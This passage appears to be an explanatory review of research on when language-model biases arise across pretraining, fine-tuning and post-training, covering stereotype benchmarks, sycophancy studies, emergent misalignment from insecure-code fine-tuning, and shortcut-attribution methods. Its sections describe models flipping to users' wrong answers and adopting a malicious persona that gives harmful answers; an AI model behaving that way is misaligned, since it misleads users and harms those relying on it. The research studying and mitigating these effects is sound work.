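| Race | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Nationality | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Social class and occupation | 47.4% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| All types | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

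The overall score rose by 12 points in the first 6.8% of pretraining and hardly changed after that. Most of the rise came in about the first 2% of pretraining, when the score reached 58.4%. The other OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B showed the same early rise. With this many sentence pairs, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the small later increase could be noise. The scores for single types are noisier because they use fewer pairs, such as the 216 about nationality.

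A score of 50% is usually taken to mean "unbiased", which is doubtful. Before training, the model had not learned any stereotypes, but it preferred the stereotype in 57% of the gender pairs and 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because of how the sentences divide into tokens. Training raised the religion score by 23 points to 44%, which still counts as a preference *against* stereotypes. The change during training is therefore more informative than whether the final score is above or below 50%.

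Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together. To test this, they counted words in samples of the pretraining text and computed

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)},$$

where u names a group and v describes it. If "lazy" occurs near "Italy" twice as often as their separate frequencies would predict, the value is 1. The researchers subtracted the value for the alternative word, such as "diligent", and compared the result with the model's preference for each pair. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to prefer the stereotypes that the text favoured, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This supports the explanation, although nobody changed the word counts to see whether the bias followed.

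Experiments that varied the pretraining data found only small effects. The standard deviation of scores on StereoSet, a similar benchmark, was 1.14 points across 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, compared with 0.84 across ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. If so, it will probably require more than a different mixture of ordinary web text.

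The timing of the rise also doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible. Later text presumably contains the same stereotypes, so a model that skipped the first 7% would probably learn them from the rest. The first 7% could then have almost no stage effect, even though the bias first appeared there. The evidence about post-training, the last stage, is more direct because the overall score was about the same before and after it.

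### Moving activations between models

A model could keep the same level of bias while changing how it produces it. Yahia and colleagues tested for this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run to another. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a pair of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the version with "diligent", and save the activations.
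2. Run it again with random noise added to the representation of "Italy", which weakens the preference for the stereotype.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one word and one layer.

They measure the preference as the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities per token, averaged over all pairs. The share of the lost preference that a patch restores is

$$\text{NIE}=\frac{\text{restored}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}.$$

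For gender in the OLMo 2 1B model before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the first-layer activation of the group word raised it to about 0.212, which recovered about 70% of the loss (an NIE of 0.70). Since about 60% of the original preference remained under noise, some of it may come from other words in the sentence, or from one description being more common than the other, and have little to do with the named group.

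For cross-model patching, the experimenters take the clean activation from the base model and insert it into the noisy run of the post-trained model, or the reverse. Activations from the other model restored the preference just as well as activations from the same model, whereas they should have restored less of it if post-training had changed how the network represents the group word. Across three model families, three types of stereotype and both directions, the NIE for the group word in the first layer differed by at most 0.024 from patching within one model. The results at other layers looked similar.

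However, it is unclear whether this test could have detected a change. The weights before and after post-training were almost identical, with typical cosine similarities of 0.987 to 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. First-layer activations are also close to the raw representation of the word, so the exchange might preserve almost any information. Applying the method to a behaviour that post-training is known to change would show how sensitive the method is.

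Comparing the weights of the published OLMo 2 1B base and chat models gave a similarity near zero, which showed that the chat model had not been trained from that base model. Yahia and colleagues used the last mid-training checkpoint instead. Isolating a training stage by comparing two published models requires first checking that one was the starting point for the other.

### Biases that grow after pretraining

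Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, gives a very different result. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven cues that push a model towards a wrong multiple-choice answer. In one, the user suggests the wrong answer, and in another, a fake earlier turn makes it look as if the model has already chosen it. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the cue's wrong answer with it.

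| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts exaggerate the difference if the base models answered fewer questions correctly, since a model can only flip on questions it gets right. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report the share of correct answers that flipped, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. So the model did become more likely to flip, and most of the increase came before preference training or reinforcement learning.

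To look for the cause inside the models, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for prompts where the model flipped and for prompts where it resisted. The difference between these averages gives a direction for each cue:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{flipped}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}\rVert}.$$

The position of a new prompt's activation along d predicts whether the model will flip. In the post-trained models, the average AUC on held-out datasets was 0.69 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Subtracting the direction from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore has some causal influence, but most flips remained.

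Most base models flip too rarely to calculate such a direction. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave them the same prompts and tested whether their activations could distinguish the prompts on which the post-trained model flipped. Those questions might be harder, so the researchers repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. The remaining signal in the base models was only 0.01 to 0.09 in four of the families. The post-trained models exceeded chance by 0.20 to 0.31, and the researchers conclude that tuning amplifies the direction three- to fivefold.

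That figure is shaky because only the base models' results were corrected for question difficulty. The amplification also differs between cues. For a user's suggested answer, the AUC rose from 0.70 in base models to 0.83 after tuning, less than a twofold increase when measured from chance (0.5). For the five less explicit cues in the same comparison, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.73, nearly a sixfold increase by the same measure. Base models seem to register a user's suggestion fairly well without acting on it.

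Qwen is the exception, since its base model flipped more often than its post-trained version. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues can't test whether this caused the flips. If it did, a bias from one model's post-training entered the next model through its pretraining data, and classifying biases by training stage would hide where this one began.

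Both research groups studied OLMo 2 7B, which makes their results easier to compare. Post-training left the model's preference for social stereotypes roughly unchanged but made it more than ten times as likely to follow a misleading cue. When a bias arises therefore seems to depend on which bias it is, even within one model. However, the two tests measure different things, and post-training might change how a model answers questions about social groups without changing the probabilities it assigns to stereotyped sentences. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering benchmark, but the 1B and 7B models favoured particular answer letters even after post-training, which may have hidden any bias.

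### A persona carried by the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats this as a spurious correlation between the task and a persona. The original training examples came from a model told to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would, so every example teaches both how to write insecure code and how to write like someone with bad intentions.

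The paper describes a model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x).$$

Before fine-tuning, the likely persona depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning on the insecure code makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, even those unrelated to code. The best evidence for this account is an earlier experiment in which the same kind of insecure code was presented as educational material. The models still learned to write it but did not become broadly misaligned.

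The proposed remedy, GRASP, finds the persona without labelled examples. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA adapters. For each weight matrix, they then find the input direction v and output direction u along which the change is strongest (the top singular vectors). They discard this first fine-tuned model and train again from the start, subtracting that part from every gradient G:

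$$G \leftarrow G-(u^\top G v)\,uv^\top.$$

If u and v are both (1, 0), for example, the update sets the top-left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. GRASP stops fine-tuning from adding to the weights in that direction but does not remove what they already contain from pretraining.

This works if the persona changes the weights in much the same direction in every example, while the task's changes are spread over many directions. The paper proves that, apart from sampling noise, the match between the recovered directions and the true ones is at least 1 − 2c/√r, where 1 is a perfect match. Here c is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the persona's, and r is the number of directions over which the task's changes are spread. This lower bound is 0.9 when c = 0.25 and r = 25, but 0 when c = 1 and r = 4.

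| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice from Reddit | 47.3% right-leaning answers | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

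The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. In the first two rows, a good task score means writing insecure code or giving the kind of bad advice in the training data. GRASP reduced the unwanted behaviour in all three cases without much harm to the task. The Reddit result is less impressive because the model did better on both measures before fine-tuning, when it gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for financial content.

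GRASP blocks the strongest direction, whatever it represents. On a narrow task, it could block the skill the developer wants to teach, so the paper recommends inspecting the direction before removing it. The experiments also used datasets chosen to suit the method's assumptions.

The educational version of the code data shows that the fine-tuning data determines which persona spreads. But the model must already have been able to imitate a malicious programmer before fine-tuning, and it presumably learned that in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues give a similar account of cognitive biases, in which tuning brings out something the model acquired in pretraining.

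### Later training on a model that already has a shortcut

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) studies a shortcut that language models are likely to inherit from pretraining. Its main benchmark, PrOntoQA, tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. In the ordinary version, the statements agree with common sense, so a model can often answer from general knowledge. The "anti-sense" version keeps the same logic but uses statements that contradict common sense.

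GPT-4o-mini scored 83.5% on the ordinary version, 78.0% with meaningless strings in place of the names, and 61.3% on the anti-sense version. Most of the loss on the anti-sense version therefore came from misleading meanings rather than unfamiliar words.

In Gui and Ji's method, CAPT, GPT-4o-mini replaces the events in each puzzle with symbols so that the model being trained can't use the events' meanings. For example, "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". The letters are random, which prevents the model from learning a new link between a letter and an answer. Gui and Ji then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the rewritten puzzles and their step-by-step solutions. New puzzles go through the same rewriting.

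| Training data | Method | Common-sense puzzles | Anti-sense puzzles | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 puzzles | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| | CAPT | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 90% of the dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| | CAPT | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

A lot more ordinary fine-tuning barely improved performance on the anti-sense puzzles. The training puzzles all agreed with common sense, so relying on it caused no errors that training could correct. For the same reason, fine-tuning may have strengthened this shortcut, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

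CAPT narrowed the gap considerably, but it may leave the shortcut in the model. A puzzle about A and B contains no common-sense cue, and the same model might well use the cue again on an ordinary puzzle. The method also suits only tasks where meaning is irrelevant to the answer, so it could not fix a toxicity classifier, whose output depends on the meaning of the words.

On CLadder, a set of causal-inference questions, the GPT models did about equally well on common-sense and anti-sense versions. CAPT still raised Qwen's anti-sense accuracy from 68.9% to 78.0% with 100 training examples, but it had no advantage with 90% of the data (94.6% against 95.7%). The gain with 100 examples probably came from making the task easier to learn from few examples, since there was little sign of a shortcut to remove.

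A later stage could also make an existing shortcut worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this for consistency training, which fine-tunes a model to give consistent answers, often using its own answers as labels. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews where mentions of "ambiance" were paired with ratings of 3 or 4. They then applied consistency training and tested the models on reviews with the opposite pattern.

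Despite the paper's title, the experimenters found no systematic entrenchment of this shortcut. With the five methods that use a model's own answers as labels, reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, and the average change was less than 4 points for each method. This may be because, under the linear update rule, the error is zero and the weights don't change when the label exactly matches the model's prediction. Self-labelling would then preserve the shortcut without strengthening it.

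Africa and Mani also tried two methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. Matching the model's answers reduced reliance on the shortcut by 13.2 points on average and succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. Matching its internal activations increased reliance by 9.5 points and succeeded in 6 of 20. If a method had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so neither result is reliable.

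Sycophancy did become entrenched. Africa and Mani had trained these models on conversations where users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too. This is also a spurious correlation, because every answer users proposed in training was correct, but proposing an answer does not make it correct. With self-labelling, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Training on the model's single most likely answers had almost no effect (−0.7 points), but training on answers the model had first revised raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. The revision step therefore seems to matter more than self-labelling alone.

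Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base Llama models and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. They measured how much this further training changed a habit they had already planted, so a model could be easily swayed by users and still not become more sycophantic. Their result may therefore be compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that tuning makes Llama more sycophantic.

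### Which biases are spurious correlations?

Belief bias fits the definition of a spurious correlation well. An argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject, but in much of the training text, valid arguments presumably tend to have believable conclusions. Sycophancy also fits if users' suggestions in the tuning data are usually right. Africa and Mani arranged their data that way, but Gupta and colleagues did not examine the training data of the models they tested.

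Other cognitive biases are less clearly spurious correlations. The framing effect involves a misleading cue, since the wording of a survival rate is irrelevant to the choice of treatment. But Itzhak and colleagues do not show that this wording correlated with correct answers in the training data, and the model may be imitating how people respond to it. Loss aversion is a preference, and often no answer is objectively correct. The malicious persona is a way of responding and involves no misleading cue in the prompt. Here the correlation is between two things that the model learns to do.

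Whether a stereotype is a spurious correlation depends on the task. If "lazy" follows one nationality's name more often than another's in ordinary text, that pattern helps a model predict similar text. It becomes spurious when someone uses the model to judge a person. For instance, in the occupation task that Steed and colleagues studied, gender is correlated with a person's job but does not determine it. CrowS-Pairs has no correct answers, so it can show when a model picks up an association but not whether the association causes errors. A model may therefore learn a stereotype in the first few per cent of pretraining, while the fine-tuning data still determines how much a classifier built on that model relies on it.

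## Does skipping the blamed stages remove the shortcut?

The AA-Score estimates which parts of training made a model rely more on a shortcut. If the estimate is right, a developer could weaken the shortcut by retraining the model without those parts. Zhang, Du and colleagues, who developed the method, tested this on CelebA and CivilComments in two versions of their paper. In the 2025 version, *Accountability Attribution*, they skipped individual updates and measured accuracy. In the 2026 version, they skipped whole tenths of a training run and measured how much probability the model gave to the shortcut label.

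### Skipping tenths of a run

For the 2026 test on CelebA, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair. They trained it on 4,000 pictures, two at a time, in a single pass, and divided the resulting 2,000 updates into ten slices. The test set had 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of hair colour and gender. They estimated how each slice had affected the log-likelihood of the gender label, then retrained the network without the slices that had the highest or lowest estimates.

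A change Δ in log-likelihood multiplies the probability by e^Δ. The last column of the table shows how this would affect a label with an initial probability of 60%.

| Slices skipped | Share of training | Change in log-likelihood of gender label | Probability multiplied by | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the highest scores | 20% | −0.113 | 0.89 | 53.6% |
| One with the lowest score | 10% | +0.086 | 1.09 | 65.4% |

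These are averages over the 400 test pictures, so the effect on a particular picture could be very different. A fall from 60% to 19% on each of 40 pictures, with no change on the other 360, would also give an average of −0.113.

Both changes went in the direction the scores predicted. Skipping slices also shortens training, but shorter training alone can't easily explain why one retrained network gave the gender label less probability and the other gave it more. Still, this is weak evidence, because uninformative scores would predict both directions correctly a quarter of the time.

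Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 5,000 comments from CivilComments, in 100 updates of 50 comments each. The shortcut was religious identity, such as a mention of Christians. Eight of the ten slices had positive scores for the identity label, and two had negative scores. They skipped three of the positive slices in one retraining and both negative slices in another. They count toxicity detection among the tasks where their method removed a shortcut.

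Religious identity is a strange choice of shortcut for this test because comments that mention Christians are toxic far less often than those that mention Black people. A classifier is therefore unlikely to learn to treat a mention of Christians as a sign of toxicity, so there may have been little shortcut to remove.

### What the gender likelihood measures

The network in the CelebA test predicts only hair colour, so to get a likelihood for gender, Zhang and colleagues presumably used its probability of "blond" as its probability of "woman". A network that relies on gender will do well on this measure, but so will one that is good at recognising blond women and men who aren't blond, since the two labels agree for these groups.

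An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a network gives "blond" a probability of 80% for blond women, 40% for blond men, 20% for other women and 5% for other men. Each row changes the figure for only one group.

| Change in the probability of "blond" | Change in log-likelihood of gender label | Effect on hair classification |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men, from 40% to 62% | −0.113 | The network now gets blond men right |
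| Women who aren't blond, from 20% to 13% | −0.113 | No answer changes |
| Blond women, from 80% to 51% | −0.113 | The network nearly starts to get blond women wrong |

Only the change in the top row fixes the network. With the changes in the other two rows, the network still misclassifies blond men, so its worst-group accuracy stays the same.

The network's confidence also affects the gender likelihood. A network that ignores gender and gives the right hair colour a probability of 80% for everyone would show the same fall of 0.113 if that probability rose to 85%. Skipping a fifth of the training would normally make a network less confident, which would raise the gender likelihood. A change in confidence therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, but it could well explain the rise of 0.086 after the lowest-scoring slice was skipped.

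A developer can calculate the AA-Score for any behaviour, so using a better measure would require nothing extra. One option is the log-probability of the correct hair colour for blond men minus the same figure for blond women. A slice that taught the network to recognise blond hair in general would have little effect on this score, while a slice that taught the network to use gender would lower the score.

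### Accuracy and the missing control

Skipping a slice can also make the network worse at its task, but the 2026 version doesn't report average or worst-group accuracy on hair colour or toxicity after the skips. A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether the retrained models were better at their tasks, or whether blond men benefited.

In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues also include no control that skips slices at random. Skipping any two slices would change the gender likelihood somewhat, so a fall of 0.113 is hard to interpret without knowing how large those changes usually are. If skipping most pairs lowered the likelihood by about 0.1, the scores would have contributed nothing. Using the scores would have identified slices that mattered for this measure if skipping the chosen pair lowered the likelihood much more than skipping the others.

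This control would have taken little compute. Ten slices make only 45 possible pairs, so one could try them all. In Zhang and colleagues' timing tests, training a ResNet-18 on 4,000 pictures took 460 seconds, so all 45 runs would take under six hours on one graphics processor. The chosen pair would have the largest effect of the 45 by chance only about 2% of the time.

Trying every pair would also show whether the AA-Score does better than a simple rule such as skipping the latest slices. Later updates tend to have more influence because less training follows them. In the 2025 CelebA run, which went through its pictures ten times, the last pass had the highest scores and the middle passes had the lowest.

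Other work on data attribution has used this kind of control. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan used influence functions to find the training examples behind particular attention heads in Pythia language models. Removing or adding a small share of the most influential examples changed how the heads emerged, whereas random interventions had no effect. This comparison makes it reasonable to conclude that the influence scores identified the right examples.

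### The 2025 test

The earlier version does report accuracy. Its experiments differ from the later ones in almost every setting:

| | CelebA, 2025 | CelebA, 2026 | CivilComments, 2025 | CivilComments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
| Training examples | 1,628 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
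| Total updates | 16,280 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues looked for updates that had strongly helped the model predict the shortcut label and strongly hurt the model's predictions of the real one. They then retrained the model without these updates and measured its accuracy on both labels.

| Dataset | Label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 91.7% | 93.9% |
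| | Gender | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| | Identity | 47.8% | 46.9% |

The CelebA result is the best evidence in either version that skipping can weaken a shortcut. If gender accuracy comes from reading "blond" as "woman", a perfect hair classifier would score 50% on a test set with equal groups, because the two labels agree for exactly half the people. More generally, with A for the accuracy on hair colour in each group,

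$$\text{gender accuracy} - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14\Big[(A_{\text{blond women}} - A_{\text{blond men}}) + (A_{\text{other men}} - A_{\text{other women}})\Big].$$

On such a test set, the fall from 55.0% to 51.9% would mean that the two gaps in brackets had shrunk from a total of 20 points to about 7.5. Accuracy on hair colour rose at the same time, so the network's reliance on gender did not fall merely because of a general loss of accuracy.

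But it is hard to say how much of this gain would carry over to new pictures. The selection rule favoured updates that harmed hair classification, so skipping them was likely to improve it somewhat, whether or not they had taught the network a shortcut. If Zhang and colleagues chose the updates with the same pictures they later used for testing, the retrained network also had an unfair advantage on those pictures. Again, they did not compare this with skipping random updates. They also retrained only one network per dataset, so it is unclear how much the results vary from run to run.

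Some of the harmful updates may have come from labelling errors. Because each update used one picture, the score can identify individual examples. The picture with the most harmful effect on hair classification was of a blond man whom CelebA labels as not blond. An error like that trains a network to classify blond men as not blond. Correcting the label would be better than skipping an update, especially since the network saw each picture ten times and skipping one update leaves the other nine.

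The CivilComments changes are too small to support any conclusion. A change of 0.9 points on 1,000 test comments would be nine comments. The identity accuracy was also below 50% from the start, which is no evidence of a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect to having trained only GPT-2's last layer, and they expected a larger effect if the whole model could change. They may be right, but the shortcut was unlikely to shrink by much because it was barely measurable before the skips.

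### Pretraining was never a candidate

All the slices and updates in these tests come from a single fine-tuning run, so the score could only be used to divide the blame among parts of that run. The original and retrained networks started from the same pretrained weights, so both inherited any tendency to use gender that came from ImageNet. These experiments therefore can't help settle whether pretraining or the fine-tuning data is at fault, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the shortcuts as having developed across multiple stages.

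The slices of the 2026 CelebA run probably did not differ much either. If the 4,000 pictures had the same make-up as the full CelebA dataset, they included about 34 blond men, or three or four per slice. By chance, one slice might have had one blond man and another six. A slice with hardly any blond men has few examples that would train the network not to use gender, so the scores may partly reflect chance differences in these counts. A developer could check this without an attribution method by counting the blond men in each slice.

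Skipping the two highest-scoring slices could hardly remove the shortcut completely, because nearly all the blond people in the other eight are women too.

### From identifying to removing

In the May 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues claimed only that their method identifies the stages responsible for particular behaviours, although the paper already included the accuracy results above. By February 2026, they had changed the abstract to claim that the method can "identify and remove spurious correlations" in image classification and toxicity detection. The abstract on the ICML website still has that wording. In the abstract of the published ICML paper, they claim more cautiously that the method can identify stages and guide follow-up interventions.

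The more careful wording fits the evidence better and matches the researchers' view of the score as a tool for auditing and diagnosis. A developer would use the scores to decide which data or settings to inspect, then choose a remedy and test it separately.

In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues also warned that people might misuse the scores. When several teams build a model together, one team could use a misread score to blame another unfairly. Someone trying to avoid regulation might use the method to hide where a model's behaviour came from. Zhang and colleagues also worried that users would trust the scores too much, and advised combining them with other kinds of audit. Unfair blame is a practical concern with this method because adding up single-step effects can make a long stage look less influential than it was.

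### A test across true stages

A proper test of removal would need separate stages, a shortcut whose origin is known, and a measure of whether the model gets better at its task. It could use the yellow square from Salman and colleagues as the shortcut, in staged runs like those Zhang and colleagues used for their correlations.

Suppose an experimenter trains a small network from random weights to tell dogs from cats on a large collection of pictures, then fine-tunes it in two rounds, each on a smaller collection from another source. The experimenter makes four versions of the data, in which a yellow square appears on half the dogs in pretraining only, in the first round of fine-tuning only, in both, or in neither. The second round never contains squares, so nothing in it discourages the network from using the shortcut.

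The experimenter would then take these steps:

1. Calculate the AA-Score of each stage for the difference that a square makes to a cat picture, meaning the log-probability of "cat" with the square minus the log-probability without it.
2. Retrain the network without each stage in turn.
3. Retrain it with the same pictures in each stage but without the squares.
4. Measure accuracy on dogs and cats, with and without squares, using pictures that played no part in the scoring.

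Step 3 matters because a network that skips a stage also loses everything else it learned there. Cleaning the stage keeps the rest of that training, so comparing the two retrained networks would show how much of the damage comes from losing training on the task.

The design needs fewer training runs than it seems to, because the cleaned versions are among the four that the experimenter already has to train. For example, when both early stages have squares, cleaning the pretraining data gives the version with squares only in the first round of fine-tuning. A checkpoint from just before the last round shows what the model would do without that round. Several of the remaining skips also lead to the same network, so each repetition needs only eight finished networks and two pretraining runs. That is few enough that the experimenter could repeat everything with several random seeds, which would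 show how much the results depend on chance.

If the score works, it should identify the stage with the squares as the source of the shortcut, and cleaning that stage should raise accuracy on cats with squares to about the level of the version with no squares in any stage. Cleaning a stage that isn't blamed should change little, and this test replaces the random control. The version with squares in both early stages is the hardest case because the network could learn the shortcut from either one alone, so the two stages should also be scored together and cleaned together before retraining.

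## How well do other removal methods work on image and toxicity benchmarks?

Most researchers who want to remove a shortcut keep every stage of training and change how one of them works. Some target a shortcut the model had before fine-tuning, but more of them try to raise accuracy on the worst group without asking where the shortcut came from.

### Finding and weakening shortcuts in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on millions of captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user compares its list with the lists for sentences such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picks the closest. Few researchers could afford to repeat CLIP's pretraining, so in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) tried to find the model's shortcuts and weaken them during fine-tuning.

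They ran an object detector over the pictures of each class and calculated, for each object s that it found,

$$\delta(s) = \text{accuracy with } s \text{ present} - \text{accuracy with } s \text{ absent}.$$

A person then has to review the largest gaps, because some come from features that belong to the class, such as the yellow of a taxi. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP was 62 points better at recognising baby pacifiers when a baby was in the picture, and 45 points better at recognising can openers when they were next to a can.

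On Waterbirds, the cue was already known. The table shows the same model's accuracy before any fine-tuning on that dataset.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| Waterbirds | 59.0% | 91.6% |

CLIP classified each kind of bird much more accurately on its usual background, so it must have learned this shortcut in pretraining. But on CelebA, CLIP was no less accurate for blond men, so any gender shortcut in a fine-tuned version would have to come from the fine-tuning.

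To weaken the background shortcut, Yang and colleagues froze most of CLIP and trained only the projection layers, which place pictures and text in a shared space. They added several terms to CLIP's usual loss, which in simplified form are

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum e^{s_-/\tau}},$$

where s₊ is an example's similarity to another from the same group, each s₋ is its similarity to one from a different group, and τ sets the scale. With τ = 1 and one example of each kind, similarities of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.13. If both similarities are 2, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the different example away. Some terms separate the two kinds of bird, and another separates birds of one kind by background. The background term can use text alone, in which case nobody has to label the background of each picture.

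| Method | ResNet-50, worst group (average) | Larger transformer, worst group (average) | Heat-map score, worst group, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.9% (90.8%) | 34.0% (88.5%) | 0.48 |
| Ordinary classifier training | 54.4% (93.5%) | 58.1% (96.8%) | 0.14 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% (83.3%) | 90.8% (94.1%) | 0.27 |
| CLIP's usual loss | 77.1% (81.3%) | 89.7% (97.2%) | 0.13 |
| New terms, using text | 77.5% (84.7%) | 89.7% (97.1%) | 0.50 |
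| New terms, using pictures | 77.5% (83.2%) | 90.5% (96.9%) | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the gains of 23 and 32 points over ordinary classifier training. But fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy, so the new loss terms contributed little to those gains.

The new terms had more effect on which parts of the image the model seemed to use. The heat-map score compares how well the heat maps for the right and wrong answers match the bird's position, with 0.5 meaning they match equally well. After fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss, the ResNet-50 model classified 77% of the worst group correctly, yet the wrong answer's heat map matched the bird's position much better than the right answer's did. The new terms largely corrected this. However, heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so this is weaker evidence than changing the background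 and checking the answer.

Results for baby pacifiers were similar. Accuracy on pacifier pictures without a baby rose from 30.8% to 96.2% with the new terms, and ordinary training did just as well. With only 50 test pictures per class, small differences would be hard to detect.

### Misleading features from ImageNet

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, ICCV 2023) presents a method for dealing with pretrained features that mislead a model on its new task. In one example, the researchers blurred a bird photograph except for the head and tail. A network trained from scratch and two that started from ImageNet weights all identified the bird. When the researchers also uncovered a bird feeder, both pretrained networks misidentified the bird, while the network trained from scratch still identified it correctly. They suspect that feeders often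 appear with a different kind of bird in ImageNet.

Their remedy treats the pretraining data as a confounder, a common cause that links the features to the label in a misleading way. It borrows a formula from causal inference called front-door adjustment:

$$P(Y\mid do(F))=\sum_z P(z\mid F)\sum_f P(f)\,P(Y\mid f,z),$$

where Y is the label, F the picture's features and z one part of them, such as the patch that shows the head. For each patch, the formula averages the prediction over the features f of pictures in general, so that a bird's head is judged as if it could appear in any surroundings. In the actual network, however, attention layers stand in for both averages and take only the current picture as input. This leaves out the other pictures that the inner average is supposed to cover.

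The full method, Concept-Tuning, also has a part for rare features, which makes matching patches from pictures of the same class more alike. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 86.56% with ordinary fine-tuning, 89.91% with the rare-feature part and 89.99% with both parts. On birds, cars and aircraft, the part aimed at spurious features raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.5 points when used alone, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points when added to the rare-feature part. The two parts seem to have largely the same effect, so the gains can't be credited specifically to removing spurious features.

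The part aimed at spurious features helped more when training data was scarce. With 15% of the training pictures, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points on birds and 2.3 on cars. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that pretraining affects the final model more when the fine-tuning set is small. But Yang and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, which can fall when a method removes a shortcut that works for most of the test set.

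### Correcting a toxicity model one round early

A developer who corrects a bias in one round of fine-tuning needs to know whether the correction lasts through the next. Xisen Jin and colleagues tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with a debiasing method, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned the whole model again without the debiasing method.

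One of their debiasing methods, explanation regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} + \alpha\sum_{w}\varphi(w,x)^2,$$

where φ is the change in the model's prediction when an identity word w, such as "Muslim", is removed from text x. A change of 0.6 costs 36 times as much as a change of 0.1. The other method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second classifier to guess a sensitive attribute from the model's features, while the model learns features that make the guess fail.

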